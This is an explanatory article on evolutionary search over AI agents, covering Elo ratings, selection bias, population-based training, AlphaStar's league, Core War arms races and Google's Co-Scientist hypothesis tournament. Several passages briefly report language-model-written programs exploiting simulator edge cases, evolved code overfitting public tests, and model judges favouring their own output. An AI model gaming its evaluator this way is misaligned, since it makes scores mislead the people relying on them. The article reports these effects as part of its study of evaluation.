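# Evolutionary and Population-Based Search over AI Agents

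## What evolutionary search over AI agents is

Evolutionary search improves something by repeated trial and selection. A program keeps a set of variants, called the population, makes new variants from them, measures how well each performs, and bases the next round on the better ones. The vocabulary comes from biology, but the method works on anything a program can copy, change and score.

The objects being searched over here are AI agents, parts of agents, or things that agents produce. An agent is a program that uses a model, today usually a large language model, to choose and carry out actions such as editing code or playing a game. The prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model form its scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model coupled with a scaffold, and sorts self-improvement methods by whether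 they change the model's weights or the scaffold.

Evolutionary search repeatedly varies a population to get a new candidate, evaluates the candidate, and updates the population, according to a lecture at the University of Virginia. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) describes the setup for agents that evolve code as a task with an evaluator that a computer can run, a population or archive of programs, one or more language models that write the changes, and a procedure that decides which programs are used to produce the next generation.

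### One agent over three generations

Suppose an agent repairs bugs in software projects. The evaluator, which assigns the score, is a fixed set of 60 bug reports, each with tests that pass only if the repair works. The starting agent has a one-sentence prompt and two tools, one to open a file and one to overwrite it. In each generation, a language model receives a parent's prompt, its tools and the logs of some failed attempts, and writes changed versions. The scores below are imaginary.

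| Generation | Variant | Parent | Change | Solved, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | none | starting agent | 24 |
| 1 | B1 | A | prompt asks the agent to reproduce the bug first | 27 |
| 1 | B2 | A | new tool that runs the project's tests | 33 |
| 1 | B3 | A | prompt asks for a long written plan | 21 |
| 2 | C1 | B2 | new tool that searches the code for a name | 36 |
| 2 | C2 | B2 | test output cut to its last 20 lines | 30 |
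| 3 | D1 | C1 | overwriting tool replaced by a line editor | 38 |
| 3 | D2 | C1 and B1 | C1's tools with B1's prompt | 40 |

After the first generation, the search builds on B2, which solved the most tasks, but keeps the other variants. C2 performs worse than its parent and leaves no descendants. In the third generation, the search returns to B1, which it had passed over, and combines B1's prompt with C1's tools to produce the best agent so far.

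Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary coding systems, with 100 iterations per run. Most iterations went into branches that contributed nothing to the final best program. The chain of parents from a run's best program back to its starting program had a median length of six on mathematical problems and four on competitive programming.

### What varies

A search can vary a piece of text, such as a scientific hypothesis, or a scaffold, as in the example. It can also vary a neural network's structure (which units or layers it has and how they connect) or its weights (the numbers that training normally sets). Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as faster and easier to reverse, and weight changes as slower but more stable, with gains that carry across tasks. A new network structure usually needs new weights before anyone can score it, so each trial may include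 a training run.

Mutation makes a new variant by changing one parent. For example, adding a test-running tool to A produced B2. Crossover combines material from two or more parents, as with D2. Whether the child beats both parents depends on how well the borrowed parts work together.

Siper and Khalifa (2026) point out in *ELMER* that a small mutation to a program's code can alter nearly every action it takes, while a larger one can leave its execution unchanged. They trained a language model to mutate written descriptions of a policy at low, medium or high strength. Over 252 searches, the training improved both control over behavioural change and search efficiency.

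A new variant does not always contain new code. In runs studied by Pelleriti and colleagues, about 30% of the lines of code that the systems added were exact copies of lines that the same run had deleted earlier. The researchers also had a language model sort every edit into nine types, and checked a sample against human labels. The most common type was tuning numerical constants, but the edits most likely to raise the score were those that brought in an outside library, made the code more efficient, or changed the program's architecture.

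The biggest change in the history of evolutionary search has been in the source of the mutations. In the genetic algorithms that John Holland developed in the 1960s and 1970s, candidates were strings of bits; mutation flipped a bit at random and crossover spliced two strings. Genetic programming, the subject of John Koza's book of that name, applied the same operations to computer programs. A survey by Ren and colleagues, who include Jürgen Schmidhuber, credits Schmidhuber with proposing in 1987 that evolution could also act on the learning procedure itself. Most random edits break a program, and language models trained on a great deal of working code offered a better source of changes. Joel Lehman and colleagues described that step in the chapter *Evolution through Large Models* (2023). FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, had a language model write variants of a single Python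 function, and the company's AlphaEvolve extended the approach to whole codebases in 2025. In AVO, a system that the chip maker Nvidia presented in March 2026, a full coding agent makes the mutations and can run, test and correct a change before submitting it.

### How variants are chosen

Fitness is the measured quantity used to choose which variants have descendants. D2's fitness is the 40 bug reports it solved, regardless of how well it would do on other bugs.

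The search can compare variants by their absolute scores if there is a test with known answers. There may be no such test for game-playing programs, or for hypotheses that nobody has yet tried in a laboratory. The variants can then compete in pairs in a tournament, with each winner decided by the result of a game or by a judge.

An archive stores earlier variants, including weaker ones, so that the search can return to them. It determines where parents come from, so it works with either kind of scoring. In the example, the archive kept B1 available. Some archives also preserve variety. MAP-Elites, a 2015 method by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, sorts variants into cells by their features and keeps the best one in each cell, so a short, simple program can survive even if a long, elaborate one scores higher.

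Selection pressure is how strongly differences in fitness change a variant's chance of having descendants. In a population of ten, a search might draw a few variants at random and make the fittest of them a parent. If it draws two, the best variant of the ten becomes the parent 20% of the time and the sixth-best about 9% of the time. If it draws five, the figures are 50% and 0.4%. Higher pressure exploits a good variant sooner, but the population soon consists of that variant's relatives, which misdirects the whole search if the variant's score was a fluke.

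### Elo ratings

In a tournament something has to turn wins and losses into fitness. A common choice is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Every player has one number. If player A has the rating Ra and player B the rating Rb, then A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After the match A's rating changes by

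K × (S − E)

where S is the score A actually got and K is a constant that limits how far one result can move a rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose an agent rated 1200 plays one rated 1400, with K = 32. The rating difference divided by 400 is 0.5, and 10 to the power 0.5 is about 3.16, so the lower-rated agent's expected score is 1/(1 + 3.16), or about 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, and the ratings become roughly 1224 and 1376. Its expected score in a rematch is then just under 0.30. If the higher-rated agent had won instead, it would have gained only about 8 points, because its expected score was already about 0.76.

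The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each player has a fixed strength and that the chance of one player beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths, following the same curve as the formula for E. Elo estimates those strengths one match at a time. Olesker-Taylor (2024) notes in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* that Elo's update amounts to gradient descent with a fixed step size on the model's likelihood.

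Because Elo processes matches in sequence, their order affects the final ratings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends fitting the Bradley-Terry model directly when the full match record is available. Order matters most when competitors are nearly equal. In the simulations in *Elo Uncovered* (2023), rankings from a single sequence of matches were notably unstable when the chance of winning was close to one half. This is a problem for evolutionary search because two children of one parent will often be about equally good.

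The model behind Elo also doesn't match real results exactly. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested it on eight sets of results, including chess, Go, tennis and human votes between language models, and rejected it on all eight. For instance, a single number per player cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Elo and similar systems still predicted the next result better than more flexible systems on most of the data, which Tang and colleagues attribute to how few games each player had played. A new variant has also played few games, which is some reason to keep using Elo to rate agents.

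### Search with a score and no derivative

The usual way to train a neural network is gradient descent. The training program computes the derivative of the error with respect to every weight, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. One pass through the network gives a direction for every weight, and there may be billions of them. Evolutionary search uses a fitness score, which is a single number for a whole variant, so we can't tell from it which parts of the variant helped or hurt. Where a useful derivative exists, gradient descent normally needs much less computation.

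Often there is no gradient to follow when improving an agent. An agent either has a test-running tool or doesn't, so the tool can't be added in small steps. A code repair either passes its tests or fails them, and a tiny change to the agent usually doesn't change the result. The evaluator may also include a compiler, a game or a human judge that can't be differentiated. Evolutionary search needs only the final score. A language model that reads the logs of failed attempts can also use some of the information the score leaves out to propose changes aimed at a particular failure.

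Evolutionary search requires many evaluations. Scoring the eight agents in the table took 480 attempted repairs, and a serious search produces hundreds of variants, so designers are tempted to score each variant on a small test.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Choosing the top scorer on a small test selects for luck as well as ability. Suppose 80 agents each have a true success rate of 50%, and each takes a test of 60 tasks with independent results. The standard error of one agent's score is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5/60, or about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of n such scores lies, on average, about (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4 standard errors above the mean, by a formula in the journal article *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. For n = 80, that is 2.42 standard errors, or 15.6 points. The top agent is therefore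 expected to score about 65%, an apparent gain of 15 points, even though it is no better than the others.

Reducing the population to ten agents helps somewhat, but the expected top score is still about 60%. With eighty agents and 600 tasks, it falls to about 55%.

In most searches the variants do differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, show that the real share of the winner's lead over the average is s²/(s² + e²). Here s is the standard deviation of true ability between variants, and e is the standard deviation of independent measurement noise. If s is 3 points for the eighty agents and the noise is still 6.5, about 18% of the lead is real, so a winner that scores around 67% has a true ability of 53%. By the same reasoning, D2's lead over D1 in the table, two tasks out of 60, is no evidence that D2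 is better. The rise from 24 to 40 is probably too big to be luck alone, though some of it may well be.

Hu and Tang also measured the effect. They had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites per generation, and kept the best rewrite whenever it beat the current instruction on a selection set. They then tested the results on 600 items not used for selection. The final selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the unused items when the selection set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. On one task, sorting bank customers' queries, the selection score rose by 12.5 points with 16 items, but accuracy on the unused items fell slightly. After the first generation, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace.

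GEPA, a published optimiser that evolves prompts, also overstated improvements in its internal scores. With 16 validation items, its internal score on a question-sorting task rose by 38.8 points, but the real improvement was 19.2. On school mathematics, it showed a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was 0.9 points worse. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so these figures concern only the scores it uses for selection.

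Evolved code shows a similar gap between its scores on the tests used in the search and on private tests. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored competitive-programming solutions from four systems on the contest's private tests and found that two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems scored. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose but its private rating fell by 1,610 points, while OpenEvolve's private rating rose by 1,606.

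Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a change, including one that chose a winner on half of the selection items and confirmed it on the other half. None reliably beat the simple rule of keeping a change if it scored better, when compared over whole runs.

To estimate the winner's score without selection bias, researchers can test it again on tasks that weren't used to choose it. On 60 new tasks, the top agent of the eighty would score 50% on average. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, prove that when selection has used all the available scores, no calculation on those scores alone can be unbiased in every case, but one fresh score of the winner makes an unbiased estimate possible. That estimate can still be imprecise. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 unused items, which removed the average bias but left single estimates off by about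 6 points. Detecting a gain of a few points takes a few hundred items. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, set aside a separate pool of items, repeatedly split it into one part for choosing among the finalists and another for scoring them, and derive confidence intervals from the results. With either method, the new tasks are no longer fresh once someone uses the results to pick the next parent.

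## Populations of game-playing agents ranked by match results

In the late 2010s, DeepMind combined evolutionary search with gradient descent to train neural networks that play games. When the networks play one another, match results determine their fitness.

### Population-based training

Training a neural network depends on settings that gradient descent doesn't adjust, called hyperparameters. One is the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. Researchers often choose hyperparameters by training many networks with different settings and keeping the best one. This wastes the work done on the others, and it usually fixes the settings for the whole run even though the best values may change along the way. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed adjusting the settings during training. In its most common form the method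 works as follows:

1. Each network in the population trains by gradient descent, with its own weights and hyperparameters.
2. After a set amount of training, the program ranks the networks by recent performance. For games, that was the average score over the last ten episodes.
3. A network in the bottom 20% discards its weights and hyperparameters and copies those of a random network from the top 20%.
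4. The program multiplies each copied hyperparameter by either 1.2 or 0.8, and training resumes.

Step 1 is ordinary learning, and the other steps are evolution. Ranking is the selection, copying is the inheritance, and changing the hyperparameters is the mutation. Mutation does not change the weights. Unlike biological offspring, a copy starts with everything its parent had learned.

Selection can use a different measure from the one gradient descent optimises. For machine translation, gradient descent trained the networks on the usual training error, but the program selected them by BLEU, a standard score of translation quality that gradient descent usually can't optimise directly.

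Jaderberg and colleagues compared the method with random search using the same number of networks. On 15 levels of a 3D game environment, the best agent averaged 106% of human performance with the method, compared with 93% under random search. On four Atari games, the average was 181% instead of 147%. The gain was smaller on small StarCraft II exercises, from 36% to 39%. In translation, the method scored 22.65 BLEU, compared with 22.30 for a heavily hand-tuned baseline.

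In further tests on the 3D levels, only copying weights or only changing hyperparameters gave a smaller gain than doing both. Training with the final hyperparameters from the start also worked less well than letting them change. Populations of ten or fewer gave erratic and sometimes poor results, because the method always copies the current leaders and a small population soon runs out of alternatives.

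Ten episodes is a small sample, so some of the leaders will have been lucky. Copying them can still be useful in these games, because an agent that finds a reward by chance while exploring can learn to reach it again, and agents that copy its weights gain the same ability.

### Simulated football

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, applied population-based training to two-a-side football in a physics simulator. Each player was a sphere with two arms and a head, and it could accelerate, turn and jump. A match ended at the first goal or after 45 seconds. The population had 32 agents, and the program picked four at random for each match, so an agent's teammates and opponents kept changing.

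Fitness was an Elo rating, updated after each match by the usual formula. A team's rating was the average of its members' ratings. The constant K was only 0.1 because chance had a large effect on results. A win over an equal opponent therefore added 0.05 points.

The program decided whether an agent should evolve as follows:

- The agent had to have trained on at least 2 billion frames in total, and on 400 million since it last became eligible.
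- A possible parent had to have trained on 400 million frames since it last evolved.
- The program drew one possible parent at random and calculated the agent's expected score against it from their ratings. The agent evolved if the figure was below 0.47, which means that it was at least 21 points behind.

The waiting periods kept the population from converging too early. With K so low, a gap of 21 points also reflected hundreds of results.

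An evolving agent copied all of its parent's network weights. For each hyperparameter, it had an even chance of keeping its own value or taking the parent's, which is a form of crossover. Mutation then changed hyperparameters by 20% with a probability of 0.1.

Some of the hyperparameters set the weight of each reward. Untrained agents rarely score, so the researchers added small rewards for running towards the ball and for moving it towards the opponents' goal. If such rewards count for too much, the agents may learn only to chase the ball. Evolution selected on match results, so it could adjust these weights. The reward for running towards the ball quickly lost importance. The penalty for conceding a goal shrank early in training and grew again near the end, as the agents learned to score first and defend later.

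The agents first moved randomly, then chased the ball, and later cooperated to some extent. In one test, an agent had the ball with two opponents in front of it and a teammate on the left or right. Between early and late training, successful passes per 100 trials rose from 0 to 76 with the teammate on one side and from 31 to 56 with the teammate on the other, while interceptions fell from 100 to 24 and from 90 to 27. In ordinary matches the overall rate of passing stayed flat, though passes of over 10 metres became much more common. Besides evolution, giving a memory to the network that estimated the value of actions also made the agents much better.

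The agents' own Elo ratings could not have shown this progress, because Elo gains and losses cancel out and the population's average rating stays the same even if every agent improves. Liu and colleagues therefore measured their agents against fixed teams from earlier experiments. When choosing those teams, they found that the teams' Elo rankings were misleading.

### Rock, paper, scissors and the limits of Elo

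Ten earlier teams played a million matches. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. Elo ranked B first with 1084 points, C second with 1069 and A fifth with 1016. The Elo formula gives B an expected score of about 60% against A (the paper reports 62%), but B won only about 40% of their matches.

Elo ratings cannot represent a cycle such as rock, paper, scissors. Rock always beats scissors, scissors always beats paper, and paper always beats rock. If all three play each other equally often, each wins half its games and they all end with the same rating. Elo then predicts an even contest in every pairing, although every result is certain. No set of ratings could predict all three results, because rock would have to be rated above scissors, scissors above paper, and paper above rock.

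Ratings also depend on who else is playing. If a second scissors player joins one player each of rock, paper and scissors, rock wins two of its three pairings, each scissors player wins one and draws one, and paper wins one. Rock has the highest rating, though paper still beats it every time. If an evolutionary search then made enough copies of rock, paper would become the best strategy, and copying paper would in turn favor scissors, so the population could keep changing without becoming harder to beat.

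*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) shows that a table of the log odds of winning for each pairing of players splits uniquely into a part given by differences in ratings and a cyclic part, which ratings can't represent. A group of m players has m(m − 1)/2 pairings, and the cyclic part has (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 independent numbers. For 32 agents there are 496 pairings, of which ratings account for 31 numbers and cycles for up to 465. How much the cycles matter depends on the game, and *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) notes that real games tend to contain both parts.

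David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed two remedies in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). One, multidimensional Elo, gives each player a short vector as well as a rating. In the simplest version, player A has the vector (a1, a2), player B has (b1, b2), and A's chance of winning is

p = σ(rA − rB + a1·b2 − a2·b1)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and rA and rB are the ratings on a natural-logarithm scale. Let rock, scissors and paper have equal ratings and the vectors (2.3, 0), (−1.15, 1.99) and (−1.15, −1.99). The vector terms come to about 4.6 for rock against scissors, and the same for scissors against paper and paper against rock. Each therefore has a 99% chance of beating the one it should beat. More complicated cycles need longer vectors, and so more matches to estimate them.

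The other remedy, Nash averaging, weights opponents using a game in which two players each choose a mixture of agents to send into a match, knowing the win rate of every pairing. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their mixture, and the weights in that mixture determine how much each opponent counts in an evaluation. Rock, paper and scissors agents get a third each, and a second scissors agent would share the existing third instead of raising rock's rating. In the football study, only A, B and C of the ten teams had any weight, so Liu and colleagues scored new agents by their weighted goal difference against those three. Nash averaging is harder to apply outside two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) notes that computing the equilibrium is then generally considered intractable.

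### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies while seeing only part of what their opponent is doing. Many strategies have a counter-strategy, which has its own counter. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the game. Its agents learned to imitate human players, then trained by reinforcement learning in a league that also contained frozen copies of past agents.

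Twelve agents were training at any time, four for each of the game's three races:

- Three main agents, which the researchers wanted to make as strong as possible.
- Three main exploiters, which trained against the main agents to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters, which trained against all past players to find strategies that nobody in the league could handle.

An exploiter didn't have to be good overall. It added a frozen copy of itself to the league once it beat its targets in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit. Main exploiters then reset to their starting weights, and league exploiters did so a quarter of the time. Resetting encouraged them to find new strategies.

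The league gave an agent more matches against the opponents that beat it most often. If x is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, its chance of being matched with that opponent was proportional to (1 − x)^p, so a higher p shifted more matches to difficult opponents. With p = 2, an agent that beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would play them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of its matches. According to Vinyals and colleagues, main agents spent half their matches on opponents chosen this way and 35% on self-play. The remaining 15% were against past main exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat.

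AlphaStar's final league run lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Its agents trained against archived players but, unlike the football agents, did not copy the weights of stronger ones. AlphaStar therefore used population training with little evolution in the strict sense.

On the public game server, the final agents reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players. They played under anonymous accounts, so the result doesn't measure how well they would do against people who could study them over many games.

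To test the value of the exploiters, the researchers trained smaller leagues on one map with one race. They measured each league's main agents by Elo and the whole league by relative population performance, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2019. That measure extends the idea behind Nash averaging to whole populations. The score is the expected result between two populations when each is represented by its best mixture of players.

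| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

A further comparison, without exploiters, showed that Elo can miss forgetting. Agents trained only by self-play reached 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 of agents that also played past opponents. But the self-play agents' win rate against the past version they did worst against averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the others, because they had forgotten how to beat old opponents while improving against current ones.

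In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million cycles of three players in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time and at least one was an exploiter. Only about 200 such cycles consisted entirely of main agents. A single rating therefore summarized the main agents reasonably well, but it was a poor summary of the exploiters that made them stronger.

### Language models that write the competitors

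DeepMind's agents were neural networks that needed long training. In more recent work, language models write the competitors as programs, so a new variant can compete as soon as the model has written it. Researchers still use Elo, for instance to rank versions of an agent in RoboPhD. In 2025, Aaron Dharna, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune introduced Foundation Model Self-Play, in which language models write strategies for a chase game and for attacking and defending a language model. The same year, Yoram Bachrach and colleagues used language models to write programs that play checkers.

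In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied an arms race of this kind in Core War, a programming game from 1984. The players are short assembly programs called warriors, which share a circular memory of 8,000 cells. The simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. The memory holds both code and data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions and make it crash, or copy itself to become harder to kill.

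The search starts with one warrior. In each round it evolves a new warrior to fight all the previous champions, which stay fixed, and the winner becomes a champion too. Within a round, GPT-4.1 mini writes the mutations, and a MAP-Elites archive sorts the warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they use. The search performed significantly worse when the archive was reduced to a single cell.

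Fitness rewards both survival and killing. A battle between N warriors has N points, spread evenly over its time steps, and the warriors still alive at each step split that step's points equally. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the other gets 0.5. Each result is an average over 20 battles with different starting positions. The simulator also needed safeguards because the language model's programs exploited edge cases, such as numbers that grew extremely large.

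To see what happens without an arms race, Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the human ones, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9%, so most had specialised against their training opponent.

The researchers then ran the full search from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that the search had not trained on. The champions became generally stronger, beating or tying a larger average share of these opponents as the rounds went on, even when the search matched each new warrior against only the previous champion. One of the best warriors beat 80% of the human-written warriors and tied another 4%. Because the human-written warriors stayed the same throughout, these results are better evidence of progress than a rising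 score within the population would be.

Searches that trained against up to ten previous champions also had 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles than searches that used only the latest champion. This is consistent with AlphaStar's results with past opponents.

Champions from different runs gradually became more similar in their results against each human warrior, although their code remained just as varied. The effect was weak and appeared only in combined data from many runs. On the fitted trend, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The slowdown within each run is partly due to the design, because each new champion changes the task less as the list of old champions grows, which reduces the pressure to find something new.

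## Co-Scientist: a tournament of hypotheses judged by language models

Co-Scientist, a system from Google, holds a tournament of scientific hypotheses and has a language model decide each match. A simulator can show which of two Core War programs survived a fight, but comparing two hypotheses that way requires an experiment, which may take months. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and its tests. The paper first appeared as a preprint and was published in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, according to Nature Asia (2026).

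Co-Scientist evolves a population of hypotheses, not its own code. Each hypothesis is a text that proposes an explanation or a treatment and the experiments that would test it. The weights of the underlying model, Gemini 2.0 in the published tests, stay fixed. Co-Scientist adds advice to the model's prompts during a run, but it doesn't breed or select prompts.

### One hypothesis and six agents

A scientist enters a research goal, and a supervisor agent divides the work among six kinds of agent, all built on the same model with different prompts and tools. One goal was to find drugs that nobody had tried against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and that had no laboratory evidence behind them. One result was a hypothesis about KIRA6, a compound that blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with misfolded proteins.

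The Generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It searches the literature, simulates debates between experts, and looks for chains of assumptions that would lead to a discovery if true. The KIRA6 hypothesis was that leukaemia cells make proteins so fast that they depend on IRE1α, and that blocking IRE1α should therefore kill them. It predicted the strongest effect in cells with the FLT3-ITD mutation, such as the laboratory cell line MOLM-13.

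The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It first discards obviously flawed or unsafe hypotheses without searching, then checks the rest against published work. In a further review, it splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and judges each separately. For KIRA6, this review listed seven assumptions and called six plausible, some of them pending further testing. It marked the seventh, that the compound was reasonably safe, as unknown. It rated the novelty as moderate because other researchers had already targeted IRE1α in this leukaemia with different treatments.

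Search makes the agent much better at recognising old ideas. When Gottweis and colleagues gave it ideas from published papers, it scored the ideas' novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with search.

The Ranking agent runs the tournament. Each new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. The agent tends to pair similar hypotheses and prioritizes new and highly rated ones. For top-ranked hypotheses, a match is a simulated scientific debate over several turns, covering novelty, correctness and testability. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single comparison, which uses less computation.

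The Proximity agent supplies the similarities used to pair hypotheses, groups related ideas, and finds duplicates. Pairing similar hypotheses makes each comparison easier, but if two groups are rarely compared with each other, their Elo ratings are a poor guide to which group is better.

The Evolution agent makes new hypotheses from the top-ranked ones. Crossover combines the best parts of several hypotheses. Mutation rewrites a single hypothesis to fill gaps from the literature, repair a bad assumption, make the experiments more practical or simplify the idea. The agent can also deliberately create hypotheses that differ from the current leaders. The printed KIRA6 text is a revision, and ends with an explanation that its wider range of cell lines and its focus on drug resistance answer criticism of an earlier version. Parents always stay in the tournament alongside their revisions, so a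 bad rewrite can't destroy a good hypothesis.

The Meta-review agent looks for patterns across all the reviews and debates, and the system adds its findings to the other agents' prompts for the next round. Suppose 90% of reviews include the criticism that a proposed drug for a brain disease can't get from the blood into the brain. The Reflection agent's prompt would then include an instruction to check for this every time. At the end of a run, the Meta-review agent also writes up the leading hypotheses for the scientist.

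### Rising ratings

Gottweis and colleagues tracked the ratings over 203 research goals, most of them in biomedicine. They divided the hypotheses for each goal into ten equal groups, in the order the system produced them. For each group, they averaged the best rating and the top-ten rating across all goals. Both averages rose over time and were still rising in the last group.

Seven biomedical experts wrote 15 of the goals and gave their best guess at a solution to each. These guesses entered the tournament together with answers from five other language models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. Co-Scientist's hypotheses had similar ratings to the other entries at first and eventually overtook all of them, although o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1 were competitive and used much less computation. When Co-Scientist worked on the experts' guesses, the ratings of those guesses also rose, and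 ended above those of the hypotheses it had produced alone.

All these ratings came from Gemini, which also wrote and reviewed the hypotheses. If Gemini has learned something false about a protein, it can repeat the error in a hypothesis and then rate that hypothesis highly. The Meta-review agent makes this worse by passing information about what won earlier debates to the agents that write hypotheses. Later hypotheses should therefore be rated higher even if they are no more likely to be true. The paper says that Elo is not the direct target of optimisation, but the Evolution agent works on the top-rated hypotheses, so the rating serves as fitness.

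Research on language models as judges gives more reason for caution. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that such judges can favour longer answers and be swayed by the order of the answers. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models rated their own writing above other text that people considered equally good. So an expert's best guess may well lose to a long, fully referenced proposal because of style alone.

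Gottweis and colleagues ran 2,000 matches in both orders and found that a simple comparison by Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured whichever hypothesis came second. The debate prompt almost eliminated this bias. It was also more accurate than a simple comparison when both hypotheses had high ratings, which supports reserving debates for the top-ranked hypotheses, but it was no more accurate on ordinary matches with the same model.

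They also asked four models, two of them from OpenAI, to rank the answers to the 15 goals. All four ranked Co-Scientist first, so the result doesn't depend only on Gemini's bias toward its own output. A shared bias toward long or confident answers would still affect all four rankings. The paper acknowledges that the Elo metric has no independent ground truth.

### Elo against known answers

GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Gottweis and colleagues entered questions from the hardest part of GPQA into Co-Scientist as research goals and checked whether highly rated answers were more often correct. Higher-rated answers were correct more often, both across all questions and among competing answers to the same question. The second comparison matters because high ratings might otherwise be more common on easy questions. Taking the top-rated answer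 to each question gave 78.4% accuracy.

The judge can therefore recognise correct answers to some extent when the science is settled. New hypotheses are harder to judge because no textbook contains the answer. The researchers came closer to that case with 200 examples from biology preprints published after the model's training data ended. The system had to rediscover each paper's hypothesis without access to the paper. For 600 ideas on these problems, the researchers measured the AUC of the Reflection agent's review scores, which is the probability that a correct idea scores higher than an incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, ordinary reviews reached 0.521, and reviews guided by the meta-review reached 0.597. These results are low for a system that has to pick a few hypotheses out of many, although they describe single reviews and debates may do better.

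Evidence that evolution improves the hypotheses is also weak. On 134 GPQA questions where a rewritten answer ranked first, the best original answer was correct 70.9% of the time and the best rewritten one 75.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −2 to 11 percentage points, which includes zero. On the preprint problems, the quality score rose from 4.7 to 5.6 out of 10, with an interval of 0.05 to 1.7 for the gain, but the scoring was again automatic.

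### What experts thought of the hypotheses

The experts ranked answers from four systems on 11 of their goals, without knowing which system wrote each answer. Co-Scientist came first with a mean rank of 2.36, where 1 is best. It also had the highest scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

The lead is small. Random ranking would give every system an expected mean rank of 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.34 over 11 goals. The observed mean of 2.36 is less than half a standard error below that. Gottweis and colleagues say that the experts' preferences agree with the Elo ratings, but that the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

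A larger evaluation covered 78 proposals for using existing drugs against cancer. Nine blood and cancer specialists, in two groups, gave them mostly high marks, and the groups agreed well. However, another specialist had first removed the proposals that looked clinically implausible, so the marks don't apply to Co-Scientist's unfiltered output.

### Leukaemia drugs

The laboratory tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. In the first leukaemia study, cancer specialists chose five drugs to test from Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked candidates. Three of them, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, reduced the viability of leukaemia cells. Binimetinib was especially potent, but a trial in patients with advanced disease had already found limited benefit. Co-Scientist suggested giving it earlier in treatment.

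The second study asked for candidates with no earlier evidence. Experts again chose what to test, this time three candidates, and only KIRA6 had a clear effect. The usual measure of potency is the concentration that halves cell growth, so a lower number means a stronger effect:

| Cell line | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (control, not leukaemia) | 180 |
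| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the control cells. That effect is interesting, but the system's main prediction about where it would appear was wrong. The hypothesis had singled out MOLM-13, and those cells were the least sensitive of all. KIRA6 was also stronger against the control cells than against two of the four leukaemia lines. It has never been through clinical trials, so it only loosely counts as reuse of an existing drug.

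The researchers then tested seven drug combinations from Co-Scientist in two cell lines. Five were synergistic in MOLM-13, meaning the drugs did more together than their separate effects would predict. Three were synergistic in KG-1a, and two were synergistic in both lines.

It's hard to say how good these success rates are, because the paper gives no comparable rate for drugs that the specialists chose without Co-Scientist. The paper also points out that a drug that kills cells in a dish may fail in a patient.

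### Liver fibrosis and bacterial gene transfer

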